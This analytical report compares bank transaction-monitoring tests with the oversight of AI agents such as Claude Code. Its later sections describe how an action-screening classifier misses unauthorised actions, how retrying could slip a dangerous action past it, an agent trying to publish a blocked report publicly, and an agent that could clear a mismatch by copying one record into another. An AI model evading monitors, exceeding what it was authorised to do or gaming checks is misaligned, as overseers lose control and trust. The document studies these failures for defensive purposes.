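Supervisors seem to expect tests below the threshold more often than they explicitly ask for them. The plainest statement is on the trade website BankersOnline, where *Standards for effective AML transaction testing* (2019) tells US bankers that examiners will test transactions both above and below the monitoring threshold. It adds that regulators have penalised firms that let their staff numbers determine the results, which describes U.S. Bank's case.

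Official documents tend to be more general. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, a manual from the council of US bank regulators, has examiners sample customers' accounts based partly on weaknesses in the bank's monitoring. The sample reaches customers whom the software has never flagged, but examiners draw it only during periodic visits. HKMA's *Insights for Design, Implementation and Optimisation of Transaction Monitoring Systems* (2024), from Hong Kong's banking regulator, lists tests of thresholds, data and functions among the processes reviewed. According to Waystone's *MAS reminder* (2024), Singapore's regulator encourages auditors to use data analysis to look for suspicious transactions that the usual monitoring misses.

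*Automated Transaction Monitoring* (2021), from the central bank of the United Arab Emirates (CBUAE), comes closer to addressing missed cases. It calls for end-to-end tests before and after a system goes live, and for checks that transaction codes are mapped into it. Commonwealth Bank's third code would have failed the mapping check if someone had repeated it after the change. Because software that reduces false alarms may also suppress cases that a bank should report, the guidance calls for independent validation that it doesn't.

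Firms have a lot of freedom in what they test. The FCA reviewed how nine investment banks tested their software for detecting staff who trade ahead of clients' orders. Most of the banks ran some kind of test every year, but about half concentrated on adjusting parameters such as thresholds. Adjusting a threshold would probably not have exposed the coding mistake in the bond software or the missing orders from clients with a direct connection. Firms have to test the logic, the code and the data to find those faults.

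### Seeded tests of the rule

A seeded test avoids the long search for rare faults because the bank supplies the fault itself. Someone enters a known faulty item, such as a fictitious customer with a sanctioned person's name, at the start of the normal route and records whether the rule flags it. If it does, they can also record whether the reviewer recognises it. They must then remove the item before any money moves or anyone reports the fictitious customer to the authorities.

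Starling's screen left out 3,049 of the 3,088 people on the UK list, so testing it with one name drawn at random from that list would have had a 98.7% chance of exposing the wrong setting. Testing two names would have raised that to 99.98%. The draw has to be random, because a tester who picked well-known sanctioned people living in London might have chosen from the 39 the screen covered. The test also has to use the live system, because a test copy may have different settings, and somebody has to notice if no alert arrives.

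The FCA has run tests of this kind on firms it supervises, as part of a programme that has assessed more than 150 firms since February 2022. The FCA's *Sanctions systems and controls in our firms* (2026) describes tests with names that matched the UK list exactly and names with small changes, such as a different spelling. Of the alerts for exact matches, 90% correctly identified the sanctioned party, compared with 75% for altered names. Both figures improved during the programme.

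These percentages are shares of the alerts that the systems raised, so they are closer to precision than to recall. If a system raised no alert for a name, that name may not have entered the calculation. The FCA concludes that firms were generally effective with exact matches, but the published figures don't show what share of the test names the systems missed.

The reasons for failure are more useful to other banks. Some systems excluded one-word names or names containing digits by default. Names over a character limit failed without an alert. Titles and other honorifics pulled scores below the threshold. On the edit-distance scale used earlier, an invented "General Ivan Petrov" scores 58 against "Ivan Petrov" because the title adds eight characters. A bank with a threshold of 85 would miss the match. In several cases the firm had to ask its software supplier why a type of name had produced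 no alert.

Money laundering is harder to seed because the suspicious feature is often a pattern across many payments. The FCA's *Synthetic data anti-money laundering project report* (2026) describes artificial data with known laundering methods built in, which developers can use to test detection software. The law firm TLT stresses in its *FCA synthetic data and anti-money laundering project report* that testing on artificial data does not replace tests in real operations. Artificial data cannot show whether a bank's own data feeds are complete. It also contains only methods that somebody has thought of, a limit that applies to all seeded tests. If a rule flags 95% of the seeds, its recall is about 95% for faults like the seeds, but could be zero for others.

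### Seeded tests of reviewers

Airports have the most experience with testing human reviewers. In threat image projection, software inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. A security officer, called a screener, who suspects a prohibited item presses a button and immediately learns whether the software inserted it. The idea is older than its use at airports, and Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, trace it to a 1964 work by Broadbent that discusses radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

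Such tests are useful only if the scores reflect how well people find real threats. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues examined about 1.2 million projected images that 728 screeners saw at one European airport over four years. The software inserted threats into 2.9% of bags. The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners detected the item in 79% of 1,184 such tests. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on projected images had nearly 50% higher odds of finding the item in a covert test.

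The absolute scores were too high, as screeners found a larger share of the projected threats than of the real ones. This may be partly because some projected images look artificial. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, had 83 screeners search 600 such images with and without the threat. In about one image in six, the threat looked out of place, for example because it lay at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. Odd angles made threats easier to find, but the overall effect was small. The researchers estimate that without them, the miss rate at the airport would have been 12.8% instead of 11.7%.

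A bank could make the same mistake by giving all its fictitious customers similar addresses or recent opening dates. Reviewers would learn to spot the tests, and their scores would rise without their work improving. At the European airport, the average score rose over the four years, and Buser and colleagues could not tell whether screeners had become better or had learned to recognize the images.

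Neither study compares screening with and without projected images, so they show that the images can measure performance but not that they improve it. The evidence for improvement comes mainly from laboratory research on rare targets, in which adding known targets and giving feedback helped people find more of the real ones. Buser and colleagues also advise airports to keep their covert tests. Screeners who see threats only as projections may assume that a bag is safe once the software reports that it contains no projected item, and projected images cannot test how well screeners search by hand.

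The number of tests needed depends on whether the bank wants to judge individuals or the whole team. In the airport study, about 100 images per screener were enough to compare people roughly, provided the images were hard enough. In the study's last half-year, when most screeners scored highly, it took 189. A bank with 300 reviewers could give each of them one seeded payment a day, which would make up about 1% of the queue. It would need 100 working days to compare individuals even roughly. But after one day it would have 300 results for the team, enough to estimate the share of seeded faults that reviewers catch to within about five percentage points.

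### A second detector

A bank can also run a second detector on the same payments and have people review whatever only that detector flags. Suppose it flags 10,000 payments a day and half are already in the queue, so reviewers open the other 5,000. If they find six faults, each takes about 830 reviews, at a cost of $4,200. Lowering the first detector's threshold from 3% to 10% would take 10,000 reviews for each additional fault. The second detector finds faults with fewer reviews in this example because it gives high scores to different payments.

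Comparing the two sets of results also gives an estimate of the faults that both detectors missed. Ecologists use the same method, called capture–recapture, to count animals. Suppose the bank's rule leads reviewers to 90 faults, the second detector leads them to 60, and 54 faults are in both sets. The rule therefore found 54 of the second detector's 60, or 90%. If it finds 90% of all faults, and that comes to 90, there must be about 100. In general,

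total faults ≈ (found by the first × found by the second) / found by both

which here is 90 × 60 / 54 = 100. Together the detectors found 96 different faults, so about four escaped both. Chance alone could move the estimate by about five either way.

The method assumes that the detectors are independent, meaning that the second detector is equally likely to find a fault whether or not the rule found it. It also assumes that reviewers judge every flagged payment correctly. If both detectors tend to find the same faults, the overlap is too large and the estimate too low. Suppose the bank has 150 faults, and 50 of them belong to a new type of fraud that neither detector can recognise. The three counts would still be 90, 60 and 54, and the bank would still estimate 100 faults. It would calculate the rule's recall as 90% when the true figure was 60%. If the detectors specialise in different faults,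 the overlap is too small and the estimate too high.

Two models trained on the same reviewed cases are likely to share blind spots, even if they come from different suppliers. Complaints, tips from the police or reports from branch staff might be a more independent source. The firm with the faulty bond software discovered its mistake when someone on the trading side reported a suspicious trade and the compliance team found that the software had raised no alert about it. A bank can routinely look up every such report and ask why the rule did not flag the transaction. The faults that branch staff notice are not a random sample, so these reports are better for finding gaps than for estimating how many faults remain.

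### The cost of finding nothing

Managers may object that these checks cost money and usually find nothing. They are right about large random samples used to catch individual faults. If the invented bank reviewed 1,000 unflagged payments a day at $5 each, it would find one fault about every 97 days, at a cost of about $485,000, while a miss costs it $10,000. The bank would do better to spend the money on the queue or on a second detector.

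The calculation is different for systematic failures. When a third of payments bypass the rule, each day the bank misses 30 more faults, which cost it $300,000. If a reconciliation reveals the problem one day sooner, the savings probably cover at least a year's pay for the person who runs it, though that person may find nothing in most years.

A clean result is informative only if the check would have revealed a failure. Of the firms that told the FCA they used automated or repeated sanctions screening, 95% had found no true match among their clients since 2022, and 98% had found none among payments. Most of them may have no sanctioned clients. But a broken screen would also find no matches, so the result doesn't show that the screening works. The firms could test it by adding a few sanctioned names to the data and checking that the screen flags them. A bank can test a reconciliation in the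 same way, by removing a few records from a copy of the data and seeing whether staff notice.

The objection would also have been factually wrong at U.S. Bank and TD Bank, whose tests found a great deal. Acting on the results would have required many more investigators.

### Who should run the checks

Managers who have to pay for extra investigators are the wrong people to decide whether a test goes ahead. The people who wrote the rule are also a poor choice, because they are likely to test for the failures they had in mind when they wrote it. If they forgot a transaction code, they may also leave it out of the test.

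Banks usually divide responsibility for controls among three "lines of defence": the business units that operate the controls, the compliance and risk departments, and the auditors. In its newsletter, the FCA suggests that tests by the second and third lines may give firms more confidence in their monitoring. The FCA found that Starling's compliance staff did not review sanctions screening until early 2023 and that the bank delayed its audit of the screening until the third quarter of that year. The first compliance review found the wrong setting within a month. Starling then had its systems tested by an outside firm, which found the customer screening effective in November 2023 and the payment screening effective in March 2024.

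New York's Part 504 regulation covers model validation, data quality, and the funding and qualifications of staff, according to *Understanding the New DFS Part 504 Regulations* (Recor, 2021), which also discusses tests by the third line. The Emirati guidance is less clear about independence. It makes the same appointed employees responsible for designing, operating and "independently validating" the monitoring. Employees who validate a system they designed aren't independent in any useful sense, though the guidance also lets banks hire outside specialists.

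Suppliers are not independent either. The FCA found that some firms relied too heavily on assurances from their screening-software suppliers, and in its own tests it found errors and omissions in such suppliers' sanctions lists. A bank should take its test names from the government's list, because names from its supplier may come from the same defective list. British airports get their projected threat images from a contractor, QinetiQ, under a national security programme, according to QinetiQ's *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)*. So the airports at least don't choose how difficult their own tests are.

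A small bank can't afford a separate team for every check, but it can assign the most important tasks to different people. One person can draw the sample or choose the seeds from records outside the routing software, without telling the people who run the rule or work in the queue. Reviewers can judge the sampled payments without being told that the rule passed them, because knowing this would encourage them to pass the payments too. The results, including the number of items tested and the number missed, should go to the board's audit committee and the manager who owns the rule.

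## When AI agents decide what to escalate

A bank sets the rule that determines which payments a reviewer sees, and the customers who send payments have no say in it. An AI agent, however, may both carry out a task and decide whether a person should check it. Most of the evidence on how well this works comes from software development, but banks now also use agents to repair payments.

### What plays the part of the routing rule

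With fixed approval points, an agent needs a person's approval before it takes certain kinds of action, such as deleting a file or buying a ticket. The routing rule is a list of these actions that somebody wrote beforehand, much as a bank sets a value limit in advance. Until August 2026, Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, asked users for approval by default before it ran commands or changed files.

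Users of Claude Code can change which actions need their approval, and many have shortened the list. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had, by June 2026, written rules that let some commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules were broad enough to let almost anything run. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all prompts switched off. A bank's analysts may dislike false alarms just as much, but they normally can't change the filter.

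An agent can also ask for help when its instructions are unclear. The agent's model then determines which questions reach a person, without a written threshold. Anthropic studied this in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). According to a summary by the software company Cosmic, Claude Code stopped to ask a question in 16.4% of turns on the most complex tasks, while users interrupted it in 7.1%. These figures don't show whether it asked about the right things. If an agent doesn't ask a question it should have asked, that is a miss, and the user may never find out.

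A developer can have a separate model screen each action before the agent carries it out, instead of relying on the agent to decide what to escalate. The separate model does the same job as a sanctions filter. Anthropic's version, auto mode, has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans since 14 August 2026.

### How Claude Code screens actions

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how the agent's actions are screened. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, run without screening. So do edits inside the project folder, which the user can review and undo. Most other actions go to a classifier, a model that decides whether to block them. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't lead it to approve something dangerous.

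The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and errs towards blocking. If that decision is to block, the classifier reasons in writing before making a final decision. Anthropic tested both steps on 10,000 ordinary actions from its own employees' sessions and on 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised.

| | Ordinary actions blocked | Unauthorised actions missed |
|---|---|---|
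| Quick decision only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both steps | 0.4% | 17% |

The second step removes most false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic also took these cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or a later review had flagged it, so they exclude dangerous actions that nobody noticed. Anthropic therefore has the same difficulty measuring recall as a bank.

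In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way and not to work around the block. The software asks the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, and it ends the process if no user is present. Users may therefore see only a small part of what the classifier flags. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude Code works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default.

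Letting the agent try again makes false alarms less disruptive, but it could also help an agent get a dangerous action through, as rejected orders helped the Bangladesh Bank hackers. If an agent tried three versions of such an action, each with an independent 17% chance of getting past the classifier, there would be a 43% chance that at least one succeeded. The true figure is probably lower because real attempts would resemble each other. Anthropic also says that the agent usually finds a safer path. In one case inside the company, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public site instead. The classifier blocked this, and the software asked the user what to do.

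Other developers also monitor their agents. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026), METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents. OpenAI wrote in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) that it now monitors all evaluations and reinforcement learning runs (training by trial and error) of its most capable models.

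### How agents differ from settlement

Matching works because two firms record a trade separately. An agent that checks its own work has no second, independent record. Anthropic's incident log includes a user who asked an agent to cancel "my job", meaning a program running on a shared computer system. The agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Checking its own work would have confirmed only that it had targeted the job it picked. A misreading at the start can affect both the work and the check, so the same mistake may make the agent both wrong and confident. Settlement has this weakness too when both firms' records come from the same mistaken order, but that is unusual.

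Settlement messages also have narrow formats, so programmers can list the fields and specify what each may contain. An agent may instead act by writing and running a hundred-line program, and a rule that blocks the delete command will not stop a program that deletes files another way. Anthropic therefore tells its classifier to judge what a command would do, which requires interpretation. Like name matching, this can produce both false alarms and misses.

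In settlement, balances have to agree, so a mismatch can expose an error. Citigroup caught its mistaken $81 trillion credit within 90 minutes because it threw off the bank's account balances. But if an agent compares prices from ten suppliers and overlooks the cheapest, there is no mismatch, and the report looks as complete as a correct one.

These differences depend on the task. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) explains that agents do well in software development because programs can verify the output and errors surface quickly, but struggle more in fields such as law, where a qualified person has to judge the result. By this argument, agents should be better suited to repairing payment formats than to deciding whether a payment launders money, since the bank may never learn whether it did.

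A bank's written rule also stays the same until someone edits it. An agent's threshold for escalating a case can change when a firm switches to a new model or rewords an instruction, even if nobody meant to change it.

### Whether confidence tracks errors

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured these thresholds in *Act or Escalate?* (2026). They tested eight language models on decisions with known outcomes, such as whether a lender had approved a loan or whether readers had found a comment toxic. Each model made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or hand the decision to a person. In most of the tests, the prompt also stated how accurate a simple statistical rule was in similar cases.

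By Chow's rule, when an error is four times as bad as an escalation, a model should escalate any decision it is less than 75% likely to get right. But the models' apparent thresholds differed widely. GPT-5-mini escalated half of its decisions when the stated accuracy was about 53%, while GPT-5-nano, from the same developer, did so at about 91%. A firm that replaced one with the other could find its review queue several times longer or shorter without changing any settings.

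DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju inferred how accurate each model took itself to be by removing the statement about accuracy and measuring how often the model still escalated. By this measure, the models were overconfident in 66% of 304 comparisons. Averages can hide large errors on particular tasks. GPT-5-mini's implied estimate of its own accuracy averaged 80%, close to its real accuracy of 78%, but the estimate was up to 38 percentage points too low on loans and up to 27 points too high on toxic comments. The model would therefore have sent people too many loans and too few comments.

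When the researchers told GPT-5-mini that an error was four times as bad as asking a question and let it reason more, it made the right choice 87% of the time, up from 65%. They then trained a small model on worked examples of the calculation, and it chose correctly in almost every case, even on a kind of decision absent from its training. But this model's prompt included the likely accuracy of its prediction. Without that information, it made up a figure and chose correctly only about 84% of the time. So even when a model has been trained to apply a threshold, someone still has to measure how often its predictions are right.

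Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) studied longer tasks in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*. Agents built on three models tried to fix 100 problems in real software projects, and other agents built on the same models estimated the chance that each fix was correct. The ranking score in the table is the chance that a randomly chosen correct fix received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

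| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Ranking score before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Ranking score after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Ranking score after searching for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

Overconfidence alone would be fairly easy to correct. If every estimate were 40 points too high, a firm could raise its threshold by 40 points and send people the same items it would have sent with accurate estimates. The low ranking scores are a worse problem, because no threshold can separate good work from bad if both receive similar estimates.

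In ordinary reviews of finished work, the reviewing agent gave 72% of failed fixes at least a 70% chance of being correct. If a firm sent people only the fixes rated below 70%, they would see just 28% of the failures. That share rose to 55% when the researchers told the agent to search for bugs instead of judging whether the fix was correct, but the cost rose from 23 to 52 cents per task. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the bug search lowered the estimates for good and bad fixes about equally, so a simple correction to the original estimates could have provided the same information.

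Asking models from different companies may not help much either, because they can have the same blind spots. For 87% of the problems, all three models made the same prediction before the work began about whether a fix would succeed, but only 13% of these shared predictions were right.

The study covered only 100 difficult problems, so some differences between the ranking scores could be due to chance. Its models date from late 2025, and newer ones solve more problems of this kind, which narrows the gap between estimated and actual success if their estimates stay the same. However, overconfidence also appeared on other kinds of tasks. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), the confidence of agents using GPT-5.1 exceeded their success rate on all five sets of tasks and with all three methods of asking how confident they were. The average gap ranged from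 24 to 66 percentage points.

### What people catch when they approve actions

Anthropic compared its classifier with the alternative of having people approve each action. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not what it measured. Once in each session, the vendor replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm because only the text had changed.

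| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester rejected it** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands and the classifier caught 89%. If the testers had also checked everything the classifier allowed, they would have caught only six more. The testers rejected 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but 5% of those it missed, so the two kinds of reviewer tended to overlook the same commands. Because of this overlap, a capture–recapture estimate of how many commands both missed is too low, at about 35 when the true number was 110.

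Testers also rejected a smaller share of the dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue or habit could explain the drop, though testers with long sessions may also have differed from the others.

Developers working on their own code have more to lose, so they may be more careful than these testers. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result. But the test is informative because the vendor knew which commands were dangerous and could check whether testers caught them. An approval rate alone can't show this. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, but most of those commands are probably harmless.

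Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is weaker evidence. It covers only sessions that the company's safety systems had flagged. Of these, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users had chosen the mode themselves, perhaps for different kinds of work, and a model graded the harm.

People may give more useful answers to broader questions. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code submits for approval, compared with 3% of the prompts about single actions. Plans contain more to disagree with, so the higher rejection rate doesn't prove that users read them more carefully. But reviewing a plan lets users correct a misunderstanding before it affects many commands.

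Experienced users rely less on approving each step. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving actions to watching and stepping in. This is plausible, but the figures don't show whether users step in at the right moments. People also oversaw less of the work on complex tasks. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, people were involved in overseeing 87% of agents' actions on simple tasks and 67% on complex ones.

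### What people catch when they review finished work

Reviewing an agent's finished work also has problems. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three small studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used an agent that browses the web and records its steps with screenshots.

In the first study, people asked the agent how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it, and only three people noticed. The second study tried three ways of summarising the record. People recognised 39% of wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each summary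 came with different tasks, so the tasks may explain some of the difference. When people accepted a wrong answer, they often said the process looked reasonable.

For the third study, the researchers built a display organized around requirements and assumptions, with links to the detailed record. Each person judged four answers with this display and four with a version of the original display. Half of the answers were wrong.

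| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Average time when people recognised a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence when people accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The published averages imply that the small gain in accuracy came from people rejecting two fewer correct answers with the new display, since they accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either one. With the new display, they were also more confident about the errors they accepted, perhaps because it put green check marks next to requirements that the agent reported as met. With only 12 people, the true effects could be larger or smaller, but they are a reason not to judge a display by how confident its users feel.

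*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports on interviews with 17 developers in the summer of 2025 about how they supervise programming agents. The developers did much of this work before the agent started, by setting limits, agreeing on a plan and dividing the job into small pieces. They rarely watched the agent while it worked, probably in part because the pieces were small. When they reviewed the finished code, many took shortcuts by assuming that the agent had followed its plan, treating passing tests as proof that the code was right, or skimming.

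Developers also tended to trust the agent more in areas they knew less about. One released a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. Another gave two agents the same task and felt more confident if the answers agreed, but the shared mistakes that Kaddour and colleagues found suggest that such agreement is weak evidence. Others were stricter, and one read and approved every line of code for serious projects. Twelve of the 17 worked for the same company, and the interviews can't show how many errors the shortcuts let through.

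Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing agents wears down the attention and skill it requires. They rely on earlier research, including Bainbridge's work on skill loss, and offer no new data. They also describe a possible feedback loop in which tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, and agents trained on those approvals may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to approve. Payments, by contrast, do not become more persuasive as reviewers tire. Mitchell and colleagues infer the feedback loop from related findings and have not observed it.

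### Agents that repair payments

Agents are now taking over the work that straight-through processing left to people. The custodian BNY (formerly BNY Mellon) had 134 "digital employees" and about 48,100 human employees in February 2026, according to InvestmentNews' *BNY, Goldman double down on tech with 'digital employees' and AI agents* (2026). The bank's head of payment operations oversees nine digital employees and thousands of people (Picker and Shah, *Digital Employees, AI Bootcamps*, 2026).

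At a conference in November 2025, BNY's chief executive, Robin Vince, said that the bank's agents work autonomously, for instance on payment instructions that lack key details, and that human employees review their work (ABA Banking Journal, *From process efficiency to 'digital employees'*). The bank's *AI In the Next Phase* also lists payment processing and reconciliations among its uses of AI. HR Grapevine (2025) reported in July that BNY planned to let agents contact managers directly when they needed to escalate something. The agents would then help determine which cases reach a manager.

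PYMNTS's *Banks Put AI Agents Through Performance Reviews* (2026) reports that the Singaporean bank DBS also uses agents in its back office, within limits. DTCC says in *Navigating Transformation* that it has begun to use AI agents "while maintaining oversight and control". According to DTCC (2026), a contest it ran that year gave second prize to a Deutsche Bank project in which several agents handle post-trade exceptions and leave a record for auditors. Winning a prize does not mean the project is in routine use.

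Public accounts of BNY's agents mostly concern speed. Forrester's *BNY Built Its Digital Workforce Backward*, for example, reports that the agents diagnose a stuck payment in minutes instead of hours and find problems people miss. To judge the oversight, readers would also need to know how many repairs the agents get wrong and how many of those errors the reviewers catch.

In an invented example, a bank has 1,000 payment exceptions a day. Its agent repairs 950, getting 2% of them wrong, and passes the other 50 to people.

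| What people review | Items they open | Wrong repairs among them |
|---|---|---|
| Only what the agent passes on | 50 | 0 |
| A random tenth of the repairs as well | 145 | About 2 |
| All repairs as well | 1,000 | 19 |

If people see only the 50, all 19 wrong repairs leave the bank. Some will bounce, but a repair that supplies a valid account number for the wrong company may not. If people review everything, they can find all 19, but the bank saves only the time they would have spent investigating. They may also catch fewer than they expect, because the agent has already filled in a plausible answer. Vince's remark that employees review the agents' work could describe either of the lower two rows.

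An agent could also weaken checks that already work. Suppose a broker's record shows 21,000 shares and the investment manager's shows 12,000. An agent with a 9 p.m. deadline could clear the exception by copying one number into the other record. The trade would then match, but only because the two records were no longer independent. The bank could prevent this by requiring the agent to check the original order and having a person approve any change to a quantity.

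BNY staff who used to repair payments have moved to different work. In *The making of a frontier firm*, an article about BNY's use of Microsoft technology, Microsoft reports that the bank's operations work is becoming more analytical and that employees now look for patterns in the quality of clients' data. These patterns could reveal a systematic fault that nobody would see in a single payment. But employees who analyse only what clients send won't notice a systematic error in the agent's repairs.

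### Limits on reviewers' workload, planted errors and reserved decisions

Mitchell and colleagues propose enforced breaks, task rotation, and shifts so that nobody approves actions for too long. Anthropic's test supports this, since testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and 5% later. But even the early rate was low, so rest alone would not have made them good reviewers. Grouping related actions into one review might help more because it would reduce the number of prompts and show how the actions fit together.

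Any limit on reviewers' workload also needs a rule for what happens when they reach it. If the remaining actions go through without review, the number of staff sets the threshold, as it did at U.S. Bank. If the agent waits, the firm loses time, but no action goes through merely because the queue is full. For work that can't wait, the firm would have to add reviewers or limit how much the agent does.

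Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting known errors in the agent's output and giving reviewers who miss them a break or more training. Anthropic's experiment shows how a firm could do this safely, by changing only the text on the screen. Mitchell and colleagues warn that firms could also use the results to monitor workers, and that reviewers may aim for a good score instead of reviewing well.

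A firm can test a classifier in the same way. The AI safety company Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared some of them with Anthropic, which used them to improve auto mode. Apollo then tested auto mode on attacks it had kept secret. The updated version caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. A test using only the shared attacks could not have shown whether auto mode had improved against others.

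Some decisions can stay with people regardless of how confident an agent is. In October 2026, four large US banks set such a rule for outside agents that their customers use. The agents can view accounts but can't move money on their own, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026). This works even if neither the agent nor a classifier recognises a mistake, but the person may approve the payment without reading it.

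Anthropic's classifier should never approve actions such as sending code or passwords outside the company, so a user who wants to take one has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Doing so takes more deliberate effort than clicking "approve", though it would soon become a habit if users had to do it many times a day. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

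Mitchell and colleagues would also separate the person who approves an action from anyone who benefits from it. Banks already do this when they require a second official to release a payment. A developer who supervises a programming agent usually wants the work finished, and so has reasons both to check the agent and to let it carry on.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, detect anomalies, interpret its output correctly, remain aware of automation bias, and override its decisions or stop it. Oversight must be in proportion to the risk, but the article doesn't require a person to approve every action, and it doesn't set a maximum miss rate.

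These duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as deciding who gets a job, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

Many of the agents discussed here may never fall under Article 14. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing a person's creditworthiness but excludes detecting financial fraud, and it does not mention repairing payments or writing software. Where the article does apply, Dhanorkar and colleagues expect it to conflict with the shortcuts that developers take. Reviewers with training and a stop button could still accept nearly half of the wrong answers, as people did with both displays in the aquarium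 researchers' last study. To find out how many errors its reviewers miss, a company would have to test them on work whose errors it already knows.
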